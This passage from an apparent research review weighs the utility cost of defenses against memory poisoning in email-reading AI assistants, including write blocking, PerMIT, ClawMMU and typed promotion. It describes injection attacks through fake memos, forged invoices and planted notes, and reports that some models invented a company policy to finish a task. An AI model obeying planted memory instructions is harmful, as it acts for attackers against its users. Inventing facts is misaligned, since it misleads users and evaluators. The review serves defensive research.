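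An early version of the paper reported "zero utility cost" when there was no attack. That result came from a single session in which the assistant had to draft an email and was scored on whether it tried. The task did not require it to recall anything, and in the more careful current version, Leong states that the study did not measure utility on tasks that require recall.

Memory Sandbox also does not restrict saving, and the planted instruction reached memory in all 2,520 attack runs, so the result has little bearing on write blocking. In those runs, the user asks the assistant to find compliance rules in a document repository and save them for later, and the attacker has put a fake memo there. With a genuine memo, this would be a reasonable request that write blocking would refuse if the system treated the repository as untrusted. A test of write blocking needs this kind of task, but the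 benign test does not include it.

The attack runs also give some idea of what happens when a task does need a missing memory. Qwen 2.5 72B stopped in all 40 runs without attempting the email, because a message from another tool had instructed it to use a tool that was no longer available. Two other models invented a plausible company policy about where to send the email and carried on. The score counts attempts, so inventing the policy did not lower their scores.

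### A-MemGuard's "minimal" cost

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) claims that its defense cuts attack success rates by over 95% at "a minimal utility cost". The defense checks memories that are already stored. When a question comes in, it retrieves several related memories and works out the reasoning each one leads to. A language model then combines these lines of reasoning into a consensus and flags any that disagree with it. It also keeps a separate list of lessons from past failures and consults it before acting.

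The ordinary tasks were general-knowledge questions from the StrategyQA benchmark and questions about electronic health records. The table shows accuracy in percent without and with the defense. DPR and REALM are two methods of retrieving memories.

| Model and retrieval method | StrategyQA | Health records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, DPR | 63.0 → 76.7 | 83.0 → 71.3 |
| Llama 8B, DPR | 51.9 → 66.0 | 62.5 → 63.8 |
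| GPT-4o mini, REALM | 71.1 → 77.3 | 76.6 → 75.1 |
| Llama 8B, REALM | 59.5 → 54.2 | 48.9 → 39.2 |

"Minimal" accurately describes only the overall average, a gain of about one point. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.2 points on StrategyQA and fell by 5.4 points on health records. That loss looks small next to those of the other defenses in the same test, one of which cut GPT-4o mini's accuracy on health records from 83.0% to 19.1%. Wei and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these figures. Most of the health-record scores are multiples of 1/47, which suggests that the test had about 47 questions, each worth about two points. Token use on health records rose from about 3,600 to 7,800.

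None of these questions requires the assistant to read an email or a web page and save something from that session for later. The attacks also differ from the ones Das and colleagues studied, which go through an email. In one, the attacker plants records directly in memory, and in another, the attacker poses as an ordinary user and asks misleading questions.

The questions also don't test what happens when users change their minds, which is a likely weakness of checking memories against each other. If four old memories indicate that a user eats meat and a new one records that the user has become vegetarian, the new one looks like the anomaly. Attackers can also exploit this kind of check. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard fails when an attack floods the store with consistent forgeries until they form the consensus.

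### What a fair test would need

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reports that a policy on what an agent may save, combined with a screen on what it retrieves, preserves the agent's utility. Such a policy could reduce utility a lot or not at all, depending on whether the test tasks need the saves it forbids. A fair test of write blocking needs sessions that mix the user's own statements with untrusted content. That content should appear early in some sessions and late in others, because write blocking keeps whatever the system saved beforehand. Some sessions should have no untrusted content, as in real use.

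Every turn and tool result also needs a label for its origin, as does any text the user pastes from elsewhere. Researchers could then run the same sessions with no defense, with write blocking, and with a check like Bhowmik's on each turn.

The assistant answers the questions in a later session, and they have to cover each kind of source. Suppose the user in the hotel example also mentions being vegetarian before the assistant opens the email.

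| Where the answer comes from | Question in a later session | Write blocking | Check on each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, before the email | What does the user eat? | Saved | Saved |
| The email | When does the stay begin? | Not saved | Not saved |
| The user, after the email | What kind of room does the user want? | Not saved | Saved |
| The assistant, after the email | What was on the packing list? | Not saved | Not saved |

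Researchers should report accuracy separately for each row, which would also make a loss easier to detect. A drop from about 60% to nearly zero on the questions about the user's later statements would be obvious with 50 such questions, but it could be hidden in an average that includes hundreds of others. Researchers should test the booking dates both with and without letting the assistant reopen the inbox, because a memory is worth less if the assistant can easily replace it. The score should also depend on the answer itself, so that an assistant gets no credit for inventing a preference.

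The overall loss is then a weighted sum over the sources *k*:

loss = Σ *w*ₖ (*a*ₖ − *b*ₖ)

Here *a* and *b* are again the accuracy without and with the rule, but for each source separately, and *w*ₖ is the share of questions whose answers come from that source. A benchmark can measure *a* and *b*, but its designers choose the weights when they write the questions. Write blocking appears to cause no loss if the last three rows get no weight, and a severe loss if they get all of it. Realistic weights have to come from data on what people want their assistants to remember and where that information comes from.

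## How many valued memories come from untrusted sources?

No published figures appear to show how many valued memories come from emails, web pages or shared documents. An audit of real ChatGPT memories suggests that most come from what users type. Write blocking still discards these if the user types the information after the assistant has read untrusted content, so the loss depends heavily on timing. Suppose that 10 of 100 valued memories come from emails and documents, and that users state 30% of the other 90 after the assistant has read untrusted content. Write blocking would then discard 37 memories, including 27 that users stated themselves.

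### The missing usage logs

The ideal evidence would be a large log of people using an email assistant with long-term memory, showing how often each kind of task comes up. No such dataset exists, according to *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026), which covers the same email-assistant tests as *Trojan Hippo Bench*. Google and Microsoft offer assistants that work with email but do not publish data on which types of task people give them.

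The team then considered building a substitute. Their tests use seven user flows, types of task that differ in what they need: memory, reading the inbox, sending email, or a combination. They thought of estimating how common each flow is by multiplying two shares:

P(flow) ∝ P(kind of memory needed) × P(kind of email action)

For the first share, they looked at LongMemEval, a benchmark that tests the long-term memory of chat assistants with 500 questions in six categories. Its creators chose the number of questions in each category, so the proportions reflect what they wanted to test and may not reflect what users ask. LongMemEval has no category for tasks that need no memory, and none of the six is specifically about facts from an email or a document.

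For the second share, they looked at the Avocado collection of workplace emails. Earlier research had found that about 38% of workplace emails get a reply. That figure describes people writing to each other, not how often someone would ask an assistant to read an email, answer it, or do neither. People may also give an assistant the replies that take the most effort, and the team had no data to calculate a correction.

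Multiplying the two shares would have added another error, because they are probably related. A request such as "reply with what we discussed last week" needs both an old memory and an outgoing email. Piet and colleagues dropped the idea and used their judgement to write three usage profiles. In these profiles, tasks that need a memory saved after reading the inbox make up between 8% and 27% of use.

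Even a perfect log of these seven flows would not show where the memories come from. One flow covers anything the assistant should save after reading the inbox. In the team's example, a user later asks, "Remind me what budget I said we had for this event." The budget came from the user, and write blocking would discard it only because the assistant had opened the inbox first. A useful log would have to count such statements separately from facts in the email.

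### What audits of real memories found

Two teams have examined memories from real ChatGPT accounts. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories from 65 people. The team recruited 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who obtained their chat histories under EU data-protection law and donated them, but 15 of the histories contained no memories. The exported files record each call to the tool that saves memories, so the team could trace every memory to the user message just before it.

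About 4% of the memories (84) followed a message containing a word such as "remember", "store" or "save". ChatGPT wrote the others without any request that the team could detect, and 40 of the 65 people never asked it to save one.

The team did not record whether each memory came from the user, a file or a web page, but they did check how well it matched the user's own messages. They first calculated what share of a memory's words appeared in progressively larger amounts of text.

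| Text compared with the memory | Average share of the memory's words found there |
|---|---|
| The message that triggered the memory | 47% |
| That message and the user's earlier messages in the same conversation | 63% |
| The same, plus earlier memories from that conversation | 70% |
| The same, plus memories from the user's past conversations | 84% |

The last figure, 84%, is an average share of matching words by Dash and colleagues' own definition, but they summarise it as the share of memories directly grounded in user context. A longer text will contain more of any memory's words by chance, so some of the rise from 47% to 84% comes from length alone. The last two rows also include older memories, which ChatGPT wrote.

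In their second, more informative check, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the user's messages and earlier memories. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as a logical inference, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample and found two reasons for low ratings. Sometimes ChatGPT read too much into a message, as when someone asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. In other cases the user had uploaded a file that GPT-4o never saw. One such user asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT saved the person's name, which was not in the message.

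The share of memories that came from outside text could be higher or lower than the 9% with weak or no support. Some of the 9% infer too much from the user's own words. But if a user pasted an email into the chat, the email counted as the user's message and could fully support a memory. Even a memory drawn from an uploaded file may not come from outside text, since the name in the cover-letter case may have come from a CV that the user wrote.

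On average, more than half of a memory's words were missing from the message that triggered it, and some of them appeared earlier in the conversation. ChatGPT therefore probably combined things the user had said over several turns. If an assistant opened an email partway through the conversation, write blocking would drop the whole memory, including what the user had said before the email was opened.

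Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found a similar pattern in a larger group. They studied 7,051 memory logs from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, using chat histories collected in February 2026. To find out who initiated each write, they searched the preceding user message for commands in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings. They found a command in 4.64% of cases, close to the 4% in the other audit. They examined only the memory and the user's message, so their results don't measure how many memories came from files or web pages.

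Both audits cover general use of ChatGPT's older memory system, which saved entries during a conversation. An assistant used mainly for email would presumably save more facts from messages, and it would certainly have more sessions exposed to untrusted content.

### Saved memories and valued memories

These audits count the memories ChatGPT saved, which may differ a lot from the ones people would miss. Automatic systems can save things the user never wanted saved. Zaman and Hoque describe temporary complaints that became lasting entries in a user's profile. In one example, with details altered for privacy, ChatGPT saved that the user had a persistent dry cough and a low fever in the evenings. Blocking such a write might benefit the user.

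Explicit requests are better evidence of value, because someone who types "remember this" wants the memory. But they make up only 4% to 5% of the entries, and people have little reason to ask if they expect the system to save things automatically. The number of valued memories is probably between the number of requests and the total number of entries.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a more direct test of memories' value. The researchers asked 87 people to compare pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, one answer came from a model that had nine of the person's memories, and the other from the same model without them. Removing unreliable responses left 821 judgements.

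| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Memories made little difference on average, even though the researchers had picked the 15 questions per person for which the memories changed the answer most. The result varied by model. With the middle instruction, people preferred the answer with memories 48.1% of the time for Claude Opus 5 and 30.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Individual preferences were not very stable. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they chose the same side 68% of the time.

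This suggests that many saved memories could disappear without making ordinary answers worse. It doesn't show that memory is worthless, because the researchers left out questions that depended on an attachment or an earlier conversation, where a missing memory would do the most harm. For example, a model that can recommend a restaurant without knowing anything about the user would still need to know where the user normally stays to act on "book my usual hotel".

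Interviews give some idea of what people want an assistant to remember, but they can't show what percentage of valued memories come from untrusted sources. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), one user of a support chatbot wanted it to preserve everything, good times and bad. Another wanted to choose which conversations it could use later, and a third suggested blocking some memories temporarily. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) asked users of AI companions about times when the companion had remembered or forgotten something about them. *What should AI forget?* (2026) interviewed people who had wanted an AI to forget something they had shared. All three studies focus on what users tell an assistant about themselves, so they do little to show how much people value facts from emails.

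Some people would also find it hard to say which memories they value. A substantial group of those interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) believed that an assistant's memory lasts for only one conversation. Someone who believes this would not expect a preference to carry over, and might not notice that a defense had stopped the assistant from saving it.

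For some users, facts from other people may matter more than their own statements. *REMORA* (2026) presents a voice assistant that helps people remember conversations, and tests it with ten people who reported memory difficulties. The tasks included recalling an appointment, a name or where an object was. In daily life, such details often come from somebody else, such as a receptionist who gives the time of an appointment. If the system treated everyone except the user as untrusted, write blocking would stop this kind of assistant from saving much of what it is meant to remember.

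### Mail, files and connected apps

The share of memories that come from outside text may rise as vendors connect their assistants to more sources. OpenAI lists connected apps and files in the user's Library as sources for ChatGPT's memory. According to its page on Google apps, OpenAI may use "eligible" information from those apps to personalise ChatGPT when memory is on, though OpenAI also says that some app calls and connected content can block new memory writes. Outside text can therefore influence what ChatGPT remembers or how it personalises an answer, but these pages give no figures for how often this happens.

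OpenAI could probably produce some figures. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* describes a feature called memory sources, which shows users the information ChatGPT used to personalise an answer. OpenAI must therefore keep some record of where that information came from. It could count how often an email or a file appears among the sources, although that count would not measure how much people valued the result.

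*Understanding Emails and Drafting Responses* (2021) reports that GPT-3 could already pick out the details of an event or an order from an email without special training. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) describes a stricter method for invoices, in which the developer lists fields such as the invoice number in advance and software forces the model's output into that format. The model can give a confidence score for each field so a person can check the doubtful ones.

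Software can therefore turn bookings, bills and orders into short entries that would be easy to store as memories. Neither paper is about how many people want that. It would help to know what share of email is machine-generated, because automatic messages are the easiest to process this way, but even a high share would not show how many people want these memories. Someone whose inbox is mostly receipts and delivery notices might not want an assistant to remember any of them for more than a week.

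The 2021 paper also suggests sending the extracted event details to the user's calendar. The calendar is often a better place for them than long-term memory, because a calendar entry has a date and the user can see and correct it.

### Facts the assistant can look up again

Losing a memory matters less if the assistant can find the same fact again. Its ability to do so depends on where the fact came from, and the value of finding the fact again depends on how long it stays useful.

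| Source | Useful for a short time | Useful for years |
|---|---|---|
| An email or document | A flight time | An allergy mentioned in a doctor's letter |
| The user | "I'm working from home on Thursday" | "I always want an aisle seat" |

Losing the flight time matters least, because the user needs it only until departure and the airline's email is still in the inbox. OpenAI says that ChatGPT can search connected services during a conversation, that some apps let it index their content in advance, and that it may keep a synced, indexed copy for Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. If the airline changes the flight, a new search may find the newer email, while a saved memory could still contain the old time.

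A memory of a temporary situation can do harm once it is out of date. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for takeaway food after returning from Singapore. ChatGPT recommends restaurants in Singapore because its memory still places the user there. An assistant that had never saved the trip would not have made this mistake. OpenAI's 2026 memory system tries to prevent such mistakes by changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

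Vendors may leave out many short-lived facts anyway. Dash and colleagues report that OpenAI instructed ChatGPT, under its older memory system, not to save such facts unless the user asked. The memories in their audit largely fit this policy. About half described the person's state of mind, and of those, 73% recorded a wish, preference or goal, while 14% recorded an emotion. People mostly state their wishes and preferences themselves, so these will rarely also be in the inbox.

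The value lost through blocking can be written as

loss = Σ *v*ᵢ (1 − *r*ᵢ), taken over all blocked memories *i*

Here *v*ᵢ is how much the user values the memory, and *r*ᵢ is the share of that value the assistant can restore by looking the fact up again. For the flight time, *r* is close to 1, but for the aisle seat it is close to 0 unless the assistant can search the old chat.

Even when the original email still exists, *r* may be lower than it seems, because the assistant has to know to look for it. If the user asks about flight times, the assistant will search the inbox. But if the user asks for a dinner reservation on Thursday evening, an assistant with no memory of the flight time might book the table without checking for a clash. The doctor's letter is a more serious case. A request for a recipe gives the assistant no obvious reason to search for allergies, so a saved memory would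 have been valuable because the assistant could apply it without being asked. Emails can also disappear when the user deletes them or leaves a job, and web pages change.

Each inbox search also exposes the current session to untrusted content, after which the assistant cannot save memories. An assistant that relies on searches will therefore recover more facts from emails but lose more of what the user tells it.

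### A worked example with 100 memories

The following numbers are hypothetical, because no study has measured them. Take 100 memories that a user would miss if they disappeared. Of these, *d* come from emails or documents, and the user states the rest. A share *e* of the user's statements comes after the assistant has read untrusted content. Write blocking loses all the memories from documents and the late statements:

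*L* = *d* + *e* (100 − *d*)

With *d* = 10 and *e* = 30%, write blocking loses 10 + 27 = 37 memories. A rule that could reliably recognise and admit the user's own statements would lose only the 10 from documents. The table shows write blocking's losses under other assumptions.

| Memories from emails or documents | 10% of user statements after exposure | 30% after exposure | 60% after exposure |
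|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.5 | 33.5 | 62 |
| 10 | 19 | 37 | 64 |
| 20 | 28 | 44 | 68 |
| 40 | 46 | 58 | 76 |

Starting from the middle case of 37 lost memories, each extra percentage point of *e* adds 0.9 lost memories, and each extra memory from a document adds 0.7. The two numbers differ more in how far they could plausibly vary, since *e* could be anywhere from near zero to almost 100%. Someone who mostly chats and rarely lets the assistant open anything might have an *e* near zero, and would lose little more than the 10 document memories. If an assistant starts every session by summarising new email, *e* is close to 100%, and with write blocking it can save almost no memories.

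The share of statements made after exposure, *e*, is therefore the most important unknown. It also determines how many memories a better rule could recover by admitting user statements, which is at most *e* (100 − *d*). That is 27 in the basic example, 9 if *e* is 10%, and 54 if *e* is 60%.

The assistant can replace some lost memories by looking the facts up again. Suppose this restores 8 of the 10 memories from documents. The net loss falls from 37 to 29, and 27 of those 29 are the user's own statements. If the extra searches raise *e* from 30% to 35%, the net loss rises to 33.5, which cancels more than half of the benefit.

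The basic example treats all memories as equally valuable. Write blocking loses 34% of the total value if each user statement is worth twice as much as a fact from a document, and 43% if the reverse is true. Both figures are fairly close to the basic example's 37%, which suggests that a rough idea of relative value would be enough for an estimate.

**The assistant's own output.** Some valued memories are things the assistant wrote, such as the packing list in the earlier hotel example. Suppose that 10 memories come from documents, 80 from the user and 10 from the assistant, and that 30% of the user's and assistant's memories come after exposure. Write blocking still loses 37. A rule that exempts only user statements would now lose 13, made up of the 10 from documents and three from the assistant.

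The formula assumes that the system saves each statement immediately. If it waits and combines several messages, as ChatGPT's older system seems to have done, it will also lose some statements made before the exposure. In the basic example, if the delay affected 10% of the 63 early statements, the loss would rise from 37 to about 43. If the system saves only a single summary at the end of the session, as in Unit 42's demonstration, *e* would have to include every statement from an exposed session.

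*e* may also be higher for valued memories than for statements in general, because people often mention a preference when something reminds them of it. A user looking at a hotel confirmation email is more likely to say "I always want a quiet room" than a user asking about tax. When an email prompts a statement, the statement nearly always comes after the exposure. Estimating *e* from a log of everything users say could therefore understate how many valued memories are lost to write blocking.

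### How researchers could measure the missing share

Data like those of Dash and colleagues might already be enough for a first estimate. The exported histories show when ChatGPT called the tool that saves memories. If they also record web searches, file searches and calls to connected apps, researchers could check whether any of these preceded each saved memory in the same conversation. They could then sort the memories by hand into facts from the outside text, statements by the user and output by the assistant, with pasted text as a separate group.

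Participants would also have to say which memories they would miss, preferably after seeing answers with and without them. Estimating a share of about 30% to within five percentage points would take roughly 320 valued memories if the memories were independent, and more in practice because memories from the same person tend to be alike. The 2,050 entries in the existing audit would include 320 valued memories if users valued about one in six.

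This method suits the older system better than the one that OpenAI introduced in 2026. When a background process combines many chats, no single message triggers a memory, and researchers would need the vendor's records to find out which chats contributed. Estimates of *e* from old histories may also be too low, because people who have since connected their email will have more exposed sessions. A study of current email assistants would have to recruit people who use those connections and measure their sessions separately from ordinary chats.

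## How much of the loss can a less blunt rule recover?

A less blunt rule can probably recover most of the loss. A system that labels each piece of text separately can save what the user types after the assistant reads untrusted content, with no extra step. It can also save facts from emails if the user approves them, the assistant is barred from acting on them, or the system stores only a stripped-down version. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, tested a design with approvals on Das and colleagues' benchmark. When every approval decision was correct, the design averaged 89% to 97% on ordinary tasks, depending on the model. Write blocking averaged 32% to 67% with the same models and a searchable index of past conversations.

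### Asking the user to confirm

Like FIDES, PerMIT uses a second model without tools to read untrusted text, but the planning model can see that text only after the user approves it. PerMIT also extends this separation to long-term memory by storing untrusted text instead of discarding it and labeling everything by origin. Only text that the user typed, not pasted text or tool results, starts out as trusted, so a user who pastes an email into the chat does not accidentally bypass the defense.

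The hotel session would go like this:

1. The assistant opens the confirmation email. The system stores it as untrusted and gives the planning model a handle, a name that reveals nothing about the contents.
2. The user types "I always want a quiet room". The system stores those exact words as trusted.
3. The user asks for a packing list. The planning model has the second model look for the dates and the destination, and gets back another handle.
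4. The planning model has to read these facts to write a useful list, so the system shows the user the exact text and its source. If the user accepts, the system makes a trusted copy. If not, the facts stay in the store but the planning model cannot read them.
5. The planning model writes the list and saves it. It can read the list in later sessions, but it needs approval to put the list into an email or another sensitive tool call.

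All three kinds of loss can be recovered this way, though with different permissions. Suppose the user later wants to send the dates to a friend. The approval in step 4 only allowed the assistant to read the dates, so the system shows them to the user again before the email goes out. After that, the assistant can put the same dates into other emails without asking, but a different sensitive tool would need its own approval.

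PerMIT keeps the user's own words, so an injection cannot alter the room preference as it could with the explicit list. But exact words can make a poor memory. A reply like "yes, always that one" to a question about rooms means little a month later. The planning model can save a fuller note of its own, with the same limits as the packing list.

Jiang and colleagues prove that hidden text can influence the assistant only through what the system displays for approval, and they checked the core of the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Let *D* be the full record of displays and decisions in a run, and *B* the planning model's operations, tool calls and replies. For two runs that start in the same state, with the same typed input and the same random choices,

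*D*(run 1) = *D*(run 2) ⟹ *B*(run 1) = *B*(run 2)

A malicious email and a harmless one therefore lead to the same behavior if they lead to the same displays and decisions. The theorem does not protect a user who approves something harmful, and it assumes that the software follows the rules. That assumption can fail. When the team audited the benchmark's code for a different defense, which blocks outgoing mail after exposure, they found that searching the inbox did not set the flag that the mail tool checked.

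### What PerMIT scored

The table shows the average score, in percent, across the benchmark's seven task types. In the last two rows, a language model, instead of a user, decides what to approve.

| Configuration | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searchable index, no defense | 86 | 73 | 68 | 99 |
| Searchable index, write blocking | 51 | 48 | 32 | 67 |
| PerMIT, every decision correct | 97 | 93 | 91 | 89 |
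| PerMIT, the assistant's own model decides | 93 | 88 | 91 | 83 |
| PerMIT, a small Qwen model (4B) decides | 83 | 84 | 71 | 84 |

Write blocking also had a harmonic mean of zero in every configuration. The harmonic mean is zero if any score is zero, so the rule made at least one type of task impossible. PerMIT's harmonic mean was 86% or higher when every decision was correct.

With three of the four models, PerMIT beat an assistant that had no defense. Adding approvals can't explain that, but PerMIT also searches memory differently, using a model that writes code to look through the store. Jiang and colleagues did not test this search without the approvals. The comparison is more informative with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, where the undefended index already scored 99%. Write blocking lost 32 points with each. PerMIT lost 10 points with GPT-5.4 and 1 with GPT-5.5 when every decision was correct,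 and 16 and 7 when the model decided for itself. On these figures, PerMIT would recover between half and nearly all of the loss, though the difference in search still affects them.

Getting every decision correct demands less of the user than it sounds. On ordinary tasks the correct answer is always yes, so an assistant whose user accepts everything gets the same utility scores. Carelessness matters only under attack, where it let through 0% to 10% of attacks in these tests, depending on the model. No attack succeeded when a language model made the decisions. However, the benchmark has only about 20 attacks per configuration, and nobody tuned the malicious emails to fool those models, so a determined attacker might do better.

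### Storing text without letting it act

Bhowmik groups memory defenses by whether they act when the system stores a memory, when it retrieves one, or when a memory is about to affect a decision. Write blocking belongs to the first group. Several newer designs belong mostly to the third group. They store untrusted text and let the assistant read it, but restrict what the assistant can do with it.

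*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name, which borrows from the hardware that checks a program's permissions each time it uses the computer's memory. Every piece of the assistant's memory carries a label with its owner, the tasks that may use it, its origins and its authority. Text from tools and web searches gets the lowest authority, called Evidence, and the user's messages get the highest, called Policy. A summary gets the lowest authority among its inputs, and only the owner can raise it. In the paper's example, a forged invoice asks for all future payments to go to a new bank account. The assistant may read the invoice and save a summary, but weeks later the system refuses a payment to that account because the account number has only Evidence authority.

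In the hotel session, the assistant could remember the dates and answer a question about them. It could pay the outstanding balance to an account number from the email only if the user approved the payment. Developers mark each tool input as one that the system must check or one that may come from anywhere, so whether the assistant could order a taxi for the arrival date depends on how they marked the taxi tool's date input.

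The room preference is less straightforward because the user's message has full authority, but the model counts as a low-authority input, since an injection could steer what it writes. If the model rewrites the user's sentence as a memory entry, the entry is Evidence until the user approves it. This would often do little harm, since a developer doesn't need to restrict details like a request for a quiet room. The packing list would also be Evidence.

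ClawMMU also lets the user revoke a source. If the hotel's email turns out to be fake, the system then treats every memory derived from it as untrusted, including copies in old backups. Hu and colleagues have not yet built the system, so they report no measurements of benign utility. They plan to measure how often the owner has to approve an action.

Louck (2026) presents and tests a similar design in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*. The system records the source of each memory when storing it, and a summary of untrusted text remains untrusted however harmless it seems. Before a consequential action such as a payment, the system checks where the most important detail, such as the recipient, came from. If it came from an untrusted memory, the action goes ahead only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the detail or the user approves that exact action.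 Each approval works once, for a specific tool, recipient and amount.

Across eight models, the design completed 95.9% of ordinary tasks, the same share as an assistant without a defense, and none of 4,032 attacks succeeded. When Louck removed the step that lets trusted sources confirm a detail, the completion rate fell to 77%. The high score therefore depends on test tasks where such confirmation was available. In a separate test of legitimate actions that no trusted source could confirm, the system never acted without asking the user first.

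The hotel's account number would probably fall into this second group. A confirmation on the hotel's website would not help, because sources that share an owner count as one. Most people also have no registry of hotel accounts. A company might have both sources if it keeps an approved supplier list and its bank verifies accounts.

In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a stricter version for OpenClaw, an assistant that keeps its memory in text files and loads them at every start. To show why stored text needs limits, they planted a note with an instruction to end documents with a short risk review. The assistant followed it in 14 of 30 tasks, although no user had asked for a review. Their design puts outside claims in a low-trust zone that the assistant's planning and acting parts cannot read. A separate gatekeeper moves a claim into trusted memory if the claim is consistent with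 what is already there.

This reduced successful attacks from 372 to 6 out of 480, and the assistant completed the user's later task in 458 of 480 trials. The team also planted harmless facts worth remembering, so that a defense could not score well by blocking all new memories. But the 458 figure counts completed tasks, so it does not show how many of those facts the assistant could later use. The hotel dates would be kept in the low-trust zone. But if the gatekeeper requires positive support, new facts such as a booking will have little in trusted memory to support them, and these are often the facts most worth saving.

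### Admitting only typed entries

A date field can hold a wrong date, but it has no room for an instruction to forward the user's mail. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, use this in a defense that keeps two memory stores. The assistant may write anything to a candidate store, but the system does not load candidates into later sessions automatically. A candidate *c* enters trusted memory only if it passes every test in a fixed policy:

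Promote(*c*) ⟺ Schema(*c*) ∧ Source(*c*) ∧ Scope(*c*) ∧ Authority(*c*) ≤ *A*max ∧ Lifetime(*c*) ≤ *T*max

The entry must match a predefined format, which rules out free-form instructions. It must also come from an allowed source, apply to an allowed range of tasks, and stay within limits on its authority and how long it lasts. The model can propose an entry but cannot promote it.

If the policy accepts email as a source, the hotel email could produce a record with check-in, check-out and expiry dates. The expiry date would prevent mistakes like ChatGPT's outdated restaurant tips for Singapore. The record could also hold the room preference if the developer included a field for it. A packing list would stay in the candidate store unless it had its own format. After reading the email, the assistant could still summarize and analyze text, but the system would deny riskier actions, such as sending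 messages, or require approval for them.

Zha and Wang say the defense did not disrupt ordinary work on the one platform where they tested it, but they give no benign utility figure. They acknowledge that it may reduce "the expressiveness of free-form memory" and call this an intentional tradeoff.

### Is the cost gone, or only moved?

| Design | Booking dates | Wish for a quiet room | Packing list | Benign utility |
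|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerMIT | Usable after approval | Kept word for word | Readable later | 89–97% with correct approvals |
| ClawMMU | Readable, but restricted in actions | Full authority in the user's own words | Readable, but restricted in actions | Not measured |
| Origin-bound authority (Louck) | Readable, but restricted in actions | Full authority | Readable, but restricted in actions | 95.9%, same as no defense |
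| Typed promotion (Zha and Wang) | Kept as a record that expires | Kept if there is a field for it | Probably not trusted | Not measured |

The scores for PerMIT and origin-bound authority come from different tests, so they do not show which is better. A general objection to all four designs is that they replace the drawbacks of write blocking with others. The user may have to make more decisions, the assistant may be unable to act in a later session, or the memory may lose detail.

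PerMIT requires more of the user's attention than write blocking does. It needs approval for every untrusted fact that the planning model has to read, even when the fact only matters for today's task, whereas write blocking lets the assistant read email without approval. In the tests where a language model made the approval decisions, it made between 0.8 and 1.0 decisions per ordinary check. Jiang and colleagues did not measure how long people would take to make these decisions or how many tasks the decisions would interrupt.

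They reply that approvals become rarer over time, because the user approves the same text for the same tool only once and groups of users can share approvals. In a simulated community of 120 users, sharing saved each user 2.36 approvals, or 38%, leaving roughly four instead of six. But sharing helps only with knowledge that many people need, such as how to fix a phone's settings, and not with details like one person's hotel dates.

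Reusing approvals also makes them broader. A user who approves a hotel's account number for the payment tool also approves it for later payments, whatever their purpose, as long as the user has typed or already approved the other details. Louck's single-use approvals avoid this, but a user who pays the same account every month may have to approve it each time.

A language model could make the decisions instead, but it will reject some harmless facts. The assistants' own models wrongly rejected 9% to 14% of harmless requests in the main tests, and two small Qwen models rejected 8% to 32%. In the worst case, Kimi K2.5 with the 4B Qwen model, average utility fell from 91% to 71%. The rejected facts are lost, but the loss is still much smaller than with write blocking.

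**Blocked actions in later sessions.** Louck replies that the effect is "added friction rather than a permanent denial", and only for details from untrusted sources. That seems fair for payments, where most people would want to check an account number that arrived by email. The number of interruptions depends on how often everyday actions have two independent sources, a question he leaves to future work.

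ClawMMU may also add friction to unrelated tasks. A standing permission, such as paying the rent every month, applies only if no untrusted text has entered the conversation. If the system loads the hotel dates from memory at the start of a session, they would count as untrusted text, and the user would have to approve the rent payment by hand. The more such memories an assistant keeps, the more often this could happen.

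A system can also store a memory and then never retrieve it. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested a memory system from his own company that ranks untrusted memories below trusted ones. The original penalty was too small to have a detectable effect, so he raised it to 0.245 points, while a perfect match to the question earns at most 0.45. With everything else equal, an untrusted memory *u* then ranks above a trusted memory *t* only if

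0.45 × (similarity of *u* − similarity of *t*) > 0.245

On a similarity scale of 0 to 1, the untrusted memory needs a lead of more than 0.54, which ordinary memories rarely have. In a test where the answers came from untrusted sources, the system retrieved no relevant memories for any of the 120 questions and answered 5 correctly. For facts from emails, this was nearly as bad as never having saved them. Karunanidhi proposes reserving a limited number of places for untrusted memories instead of lowering their scores, but he has not built this.

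His other results show the risk of letting the assistant read such memories freely. Plain false statements that made up 1.2% of the store reduced accuracy from 85% to 30%, and a filter that looks for suspicious text blocked none of the 360. Louck says that untrusted memories can still bias answers in his design, and Hu and colleagues do not guarantee that stored facts are correct. An assistant that remembers the hotel's dates will also remember a wrong date from a fake email. The wrong date might not lead it to make a payment, but it could still tell the user to travel on the wrong day.

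Nobody has measured how much detail typed promotion loses, but Jiang and colleagues tested a rough stand-in, an 80-character limit on each memory. Average utility fell by 5 to 18 points with the explicit list and by 4 to 16 with the searchable index. With Mem0 it fell by at most 3 points, probably because Mem0 already stores short facts. Some attacks still worked, including 30% of those against GPT-5.4 with the searchable index, so a length limit alone is not enough for security.

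Typed fields could lose either less or more than this. A date is saved intact, but a preference such as "a quiet room, unless it's only for one night" may become "quiet room". The user would then have to restate the exception or accept the wrong booking.

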